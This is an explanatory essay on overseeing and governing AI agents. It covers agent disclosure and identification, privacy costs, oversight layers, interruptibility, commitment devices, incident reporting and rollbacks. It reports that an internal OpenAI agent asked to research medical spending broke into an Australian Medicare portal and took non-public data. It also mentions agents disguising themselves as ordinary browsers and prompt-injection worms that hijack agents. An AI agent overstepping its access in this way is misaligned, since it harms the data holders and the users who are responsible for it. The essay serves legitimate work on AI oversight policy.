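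Ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and another six showed only summaries of their reasoning. Twelve either gave no information about usage or only notified users when they reached a limit. For 21 agents, the team found no documented default of disclosing that they were AI. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, companies had published safety tests of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents.

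These figures measure disclosure, and a company may monitor its agents closely without publishing anything about it. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The Index describes the market as of 31 December 2025, so some gaps may have closed since. Kevin Wei and Noam Kolt co-wrote both the Index and *Visibility into AI Agents*.

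### Agents without a deployer

Most of these measures depend on a deployer, which can see an agent's inputs and outputs because it operates the agent. For agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues suggest two other kinds of company that could take the deployer's role.

Cloud computing companies could ask customers who use a lot of computing power to prove that their agents have identifiers or logs. Anyone running a vast number of agents needs that much power, and renting it is usually cheaper than buying the hardware. But the company would first have to work out that the customer is running agents. This approach would also miss anyone who owns enough hardware, as well as small deployments, such as a single agent running a scam from a home computer.

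The other route is through the services that agents use, which could refuse or limit agents without a trusted ID. However, an agent can avoid a bank's interface for agents and use the bank's ordinary website as a person would. Chan and colleagues foresaw this in 2024 but hoped that most developers would still choose the official interfaces, which are more convenient.

By the end of 2025, some developers had chosen not to have their agents identify themselves to websites. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only seven had stable, published details that websites could use to recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity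 has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user, and so need not obey the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors.

A service could demand proof of human identity for risky actions, but agents might forge identity documents or steal real ones. Services also have commercial reasons to turn agents away. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent can compare prices and complete a purchase without its user ever seeing an advertisement. A shop that can recognise agents could block them to protect its advertising income while claiming to do so for security.

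### The case against collecting all this

If people hand much of their lives to agents, information about an agent is also information about its user. Flanagan, a writer on digital identity, gives the example of someone looking for a flight. Ordinary web tracking might reveal that they visited several airlines' websites, but their instructions to an agent could reveal a medical condition, the most they can pay, and that they are travelling to a job interview their employer must not find out about.

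Flanagan mainly worries that identifiers will let different services connect what they know about a user. A pharmacy, a landlord and a recruiter might each deal with the same agent without learning the user's name. If the agent shows all three the same identifier, they or a data broker could combine their records, which might be enough to identify the user.

The information would also collect in very few places. Chan and colleagues concede that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because agents' interactions with everyone else go through deployers. A government that wanted to watch what thousands of people were doing could go to one company. A few companies also dominate cloud computing, and monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.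 Concentration makes some oversight easier, since one company might hold the records of both pricing agents, but that company could then read both shops' private business.

If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers however much they logged, and even if their agents worked badly in the user's language. Shavit and colleagues add that people who know they are being observed may censor themselves, and that authoritarian governments could use monitoring as a means of control. The scheme could also reduce safety by pushing users towards a few deployers, because correlated failures are larger when more people depend on the same systems.

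In May 2026 Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, for a session on agents that act for users across many services, where auditing is difficult. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the same month, describes an audit trail that would let an investigator reconstruct "the full chain from user intent to execution". Such a trail would help to settle who was responsible for a bad purchase, but it would also contain the information the traveller wanted to hide.

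The IETF declined Kühlewind's request in July but held a session on the subject at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside time for privacy and for the difference between logging and auditing. Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting afterwards, does not reject identification, and sees liability as perhaps the best reason for it. But she argues that different purposes need different information, and that some need no identity at all. For example, a service can check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it.

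### Limiting what each party sees

Chan and colleagues raised many of these privacy objections. They would match the amount of information collected to the risk, as with agent cards. An agent that trades on financial markets might face rules at least as strict as those for human traders, while an agent that plans holidays might face almost none. Services could require identifiers for access to, for instance, laboratories that handle pathogens, and governments could start with large businesses and leave personal use alone.

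They would also limit how much detail a party can see and how many records it can access. A party might see only totals, individual records without names, or records that identify the user. Its access could range from all records to a few that it has to request with a compelling reason.

In the case of the two kettle shops, a competition authority might first receive only a list of products whose prices have risen together without a rise in costs. If the kettle prices looked suspicious, it could ask for the two agents' instructions over those ten weeks, with the shops' names removed. It would learn the names only after showing an independent adjudicator why it needed them. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission already does something similar in one market. It collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers.

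These limits would reduce what regulators and counterparties see, but the deployer would still hold the full records. Chan and colleagues mention as worth exploring the idea that users or their representatives could control the data through a trust. Access rules also offer little protection against a government that can change them or a thief who breaks in. Keeping no records is safest, which favours real-time monitoring wherever it is good enough.

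Chan and colleagues propose starting with voluntary standards and free software for adding identifiers, so that users don't have to depend on a few certified deployers. Together with a free issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, these would let people who run their own agents keep using banks and shops. Courts could also treat compliance as a point in a user's favour when deciding liability for harm. These measures answer the worry about lock-in fairly well, but a free identifier can link a person's activities as easily as a paid one. Chan and colleagues also admit that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use, so it could be only the users who comply who lose privacy.

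Even complete visibility would not be enough if people can do nothing about the harms they suffer. Tenants might get proof that a pricing algorithm had raised their rent and still have to pay it. Chan and colleagues concede this, citing *Seeing without Knowing*, a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford on the limits of transparency. They suggest that future work look for a wider range of policies, infrastructure that can prevent harms or defend against them, and ways to give the public more influence over AI.

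## Shared infrastructure for agents, and whether it has to be new

Records of what agents have done are of limited use unless someone can also stop an agent, hold it to an agreement or undo its mistakes. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues look for ways to do this with technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent, which they call agent infrastructure. This infrastructure often complements system-level interventions, which change the AI system itself, for example through further training or prompting. In road safety, driver training is the equivalent of a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras are infrastructure.

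The definition excludes the memory and computing power that an agent needs to run. It also excludes laws, though infrastructure can make them easier to apply. For example, a court can do little about an agent's mistakes if it cannot find the user. A registry that links agents to users could help the court do so, but it would not settle who should pay.

Agent infrastructure has three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents or people. It includes the agent IDs, identity binding and certificates described earlier. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with services and each other, through agent channels, oversight layers, communication protocols and commitment devices. Response infrastructure helps people detect and repair harm, through incident reporting and rollbacks.

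### Separating agents and stopping them

An agent channel separates agents' traffic with a service from other traffic. A shop could offer agents their own software interface, or network operators could reserve a block of IP addresses for them. Suppose a worm spreads as text that hijacks each agent that reads it and makes the agent pass it on. The shop could close the agent channel until the danger passed, and human customers could keep shopping. A simple interface also gives attackers fewer places to hide a prompt injection than a web page does.

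A separate channel for agents offers little protection if agents don't use it. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them with faster responses and looser limits on requests. In early 2025 agents still struggled with websites built for people, which gave them a reason to prefer something simpler, but Chan and colleagues warned that this might not last. Staufer and colleagues found that by the end of that year some agents were already presenting themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. An agent can also write a conventional program to contact the shop, which makes it hard to say what counts as agent traffic.

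An oversight layer combines a monitor, which detects when someone should step in, with an interface for doing so. If a prompt injection leads an agent to start emptying a bank account, the layer can hold the transfer so that the user can reject it. Users can also help a stuck agent without restarting the task. The main weakness is human attention, since people ignore warnings that come too often and tend to trust automated systems too much. Chan and colleagues also doubt that the market will provide enough oversight. An AI company that earns money from its agents' purchases might not want to give users an easy way to limit them.

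Oversight helps little if nobody can stop an agent cleanly after a warning. Shavit and colleagues call this ability interruptibility. They suggest that a user should always be able to end an agent's work or withdraw a single power, such as access to a bank account. In one of their examples, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when the user shuts it down. The agent could prepare for this in advance, for instance with a script that automatically tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. The shutdown should also stop every sub-agent, because one assigned the remaining invitations might otherwise still send them.

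Fallbacks get harder to prepare as tasks get more complicated, and safely winding down a large task might require another agent. Some users will also be unwilling or unable to stop an agent that is causing harm. The deployer or the data centre could stop it instead, but they would need to know roughly which agents they were running. Shavit and colleagues also worry that societies could depend on some agents so heavily that stopping them would be like switching off the electric grid.

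### Letting agents make binding agreements

Agents that work together need a communication protocol, which sets the rules for messages, and a technical system to address and deliver them. Agents could use this infrastructure to warn one another about a security flaw or agree on how to handle confidential information. But spammers could use it too, worms could spread through it, and a directory of agents' addresses would give scammers a list of targets. Companies that depend on advertising might prefer a protocol that makes adverts hard to block.

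A commitment device makes an agent's promises believable by enforcing them, as escrow payments and legal contracts do for people. Communication alone does not make them believable. Suppose two firms' agents have each promised to share data for a joint project. An agent cooperates if it shares its data, and defects if it takes the other's data and sends nothing useful back. The table shows what an agent earns, with and without a deposit that it forfeits if it defects.

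| The agent's choice | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no deposit | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, deposit of 3 | 2 | −2 |

Without a deposit, defecting earns an agent more whatever the other agent does, so both defect and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. With a deposit of 3, which an agent gets back in full if it cooperates, cooperating earns more whatever the other does. Any deposit above 2 would work, because 2 is the most an agent can gain by defecting.

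Enforcing this requires both agents to pay their deposits before either acts, and their users must be unable to take the money back early. Whoever holds the deposits must also be able to detect defection. If the holder catches defectors with probability *p*, a defector expects to lose 3*p*, which outweighs the gain of 2 only if *p* is above two-thirds. If the holder catches only half of them, the deposit has to be more than 4. An honest agent that often loses its deposit by mistake has less reason to stay honest. Compensating victims out of forfeited deposits would let an agent profit from a false accusation, even though it seems fair.

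A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, could hold the deposits. Chan and colleagues think agents could use existing smart contracts much as people do. However, these programs need reliable digital evidence. A smart contract could confirm that a file had arrived, but probably not that its data were genuine.

The agent also needs authority to risk its user's money. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open legal question whether an agent's actions bind its user under contract law.

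Even a deposit that works perfectly can harm outsiders. The two kettle shops could use one to keep their prices at $35, with each agent forfeiting its deposit if it undercut the other. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperation among agents can harm everyone outside the agreement.

### Reporting incidents, and the Medicare breach

A deployer may never learn what its agent did to others. If agent A sends agent B an infectious prompt, the harm shows up in B. Chan and colleagues therefore want people and agents that witness an incident to be able to report it, and want ways to filter and respond to the reports. Reports from counterparties would be especially useful for agents that people run themselves, which no deployer monitors. But a counterparty may know almost nothing about an anonymous agent, and attackers could hide real incidents among convincing false reports.

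A breach in Australia in June 2026 went differently. An internal OpenAI agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament:

- 19 June: the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
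- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff find the email in a daily check.
- 15 September: they confirm that the flaw exists.

The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, about three months after the breach. In this case the developer found the incident in its own records and told the victim. Developers therefore need a way to report incidents to victims, and victims need a way to report them to developers.

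The delay had several causes. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a duty to report could have shortened that period only if it also made the company look sooner. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. A legal deadline would have helped most at this stage. The news took the last nine days to get from a public inbox to the right people in government. Fixing that takes a dedicated contact and someone on duty rather than a new protocol.

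OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its email said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But other intruders could still have found the flaw for almost three months.

In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. The official review behind the plans made a more tentative recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

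If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, penalties could give the company less reason to search its old records. Chan and colleagues mention confidential reporting, as in aviation, as a way to make companies less reluctant to report incidents, but they also think accountability will probably require some government intervention.

### Undoing mistakes

Rollback infrastructure lets someone void or reverse an agent's actions. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and researchers have built software that returns a language-model agent's work to an earlier saved state. Two users could also agree that a trade between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other.

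Some actions cannot be reversed, such as a robot injuring someone or a leak of a file that people have already read. Sellers may also resist reversals, because they cannot plan well if buyers' agents cancel orders unpredictably.

The less obvious problem is moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else pays for their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a $500 mistake in 1% of purchases, and its user can prevent this by checking each purchase, which takes $2 worth of time. The expected loss is $5 per purchase, so checking is worthwhile. If the user can reverse any mistake free of charge, checking saves the user nothing, and the seller bears the $5. If the user has to pay half the cost of each mistake, the user's expected loss is $2.50, so checking is worthwhile again. Chan and colleagues suggest such co-payments, along with insurance premiums and deductibles. Easy rollbacks would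 also weaken developers' incentive to build good oversight layers.

### Would better agents be enough?

The deposit example supports premise 3, that changing the agents themselves is not enough, at least where users' interests conflict. Both agents may be doing what their users want, so training them to follow instructions better would not help. A developer could train an agent to always cooperate, but it would earn nothing against a defector, and its user would have a good reason to replace it. Training would not prevent deliberate misuse either, since a swindler will not choose an agent that refuses to run scams. Even when an agent is safe, a bank that has never dealt with it needs some way to find that out.

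Premise 3 is weaker for ordinary mistakes. A sufficiently reliable assistant would not buy a plane ticket when its user wanted cheesecake supplies, so nobody would need to cancel the purchase. How much infrastructure societies need for such cases depends on how reliable agents become.

Whether outside systems can supply what is missing (premise 4) depends even more on the type of harm. If all the trading agents had to use an agent channel, it could interrupt a feedback loop, as a circuit breaker does on an exchange. An agent channel could also slow a worm. But none of the six kinds of infrastructure would have processed the 9,800 loan applications left over after a shared fault. Incident reports might help uncover a slow rise in rents, but only if tenants or their agents noticed something worth reporting.

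In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues argue mainly from trust, accountability and cooperation, and they leave out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment to keep the subject manageable. They expect infrastructure to be as indispensable to agents as HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections, is to the internet. But they list research directions rather than report experiments, and they say the infrastructure could simply extend existing systems. The claim that systemic risks require new infrastructure is therefore stronger than any the paper makes.

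### How much already exists

The obvious objection is that existing login, payment and security systems may be good enough. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's general view that familiar measures can handle AI, but the detailed version comes from Chan and colleagues themselves, who list existing alternatives to each of their proposals. As of 2025, the main ones were:

| Proposal | What already existed | What was missing |
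|---|---|---|
| Agent channels | Software interfaces, CAPTCHAs | A reliable way to recognise agents |
| Oversight layers | Account freezes, login alerts, some agent software | Smooth ways to interrupt an agent and give it new information |
| Communication protocols | Email, messaging apps, HTTP | Sign-up without a human, messages to many agents at once |
| Commitment devices | Escrow, contracts, smart contracts | Digital evidence about physical facts |
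| Incident reporting | Rewards for finding software flaws, public databases | Reports from agents, and a commitment by someone to respond |
| Rollbacks | Card refunds, removal of posts | Coverage of more fields, capacity for many more requests |

Most of these gaps look like reasons to extend an existing system. The case for building something new is stronger when agents with different owners deal directly with each other. A bank can make a customer log in, but Chan and colleagues knew of no comparable way for two agents to authenticate each other. Even then, builders can reuse much of the existing infrastructure. For example, Google's A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, runs over HTTP, the standard web protocol.

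### Adoption and control

Chan and colleagues also raise three objections about what happens after someone builds the infrastructure. One is that it may go unused. A communication protocol is useless if no other agent understands it, so a protocol with powerful backers has an advantage over a better one without them. Google introduced A2A with large companies as partners. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, has also had a large company behind it from the start.

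Powerful backers bring a different risk, since a dominant company could make its system incompatible with its competitors'. An agent developer might refuse to recognise IDs or reputations from elsewhere, just as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has encouraged compatibility between messaging services, but Chan and colleagues are unsure whether similar rules could work for agents. Neutral ownership may help. In 2025 Google and Anthropic each gave their protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. This makes it harder for either company to shut out rivals, though companies with many engineers can still strongly influence how a protocol develops.

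Standards bodies are another possible source of shared infrastructure. At the IETF, one group is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content for purposes such as training. It does not enforce those wishes or check who is visiting a site. A second group, Web Bot Auth, is working on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors, which would help websites that want to treat agents separately. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, hosts a community group on web agents. According to *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026), new AI standards groups seem to appear almost weekly, but the W3C and the IETF duplicate each other's work less than one might expect. That is mildly encouraging for compatibility, although websites and developers still need to adopt the standards once they are published.

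The remaining objection is that a bad standard may become permanent. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, but BGP cannot check whether this information is true. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally sent its false routing information abroad. Other networks used it, and YouTube went down worldwide. Engineers have since developed a verifiable version of BGP, but networks have been slow to adopt it because each gains little from switching until many others have switched.

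The outage was also a correlated failure, caused by the infrastructure that connected the networks. If most agents came to rely on one ID system or message protocol, a flaw in it could affect all of them, however different the agents were. Chan and colleagues reply that the builders of agent infrastructure should adopt good procedures for updating it, but they do not specify any. Oversight layers and rollbacks carry less of this risk, because a single company can install them, benefit from them at once and replace them without waiting for anyone else. The paper suggests that groups with few resources might therefore concentrate on these, though it takes no explicit position on what to build first.
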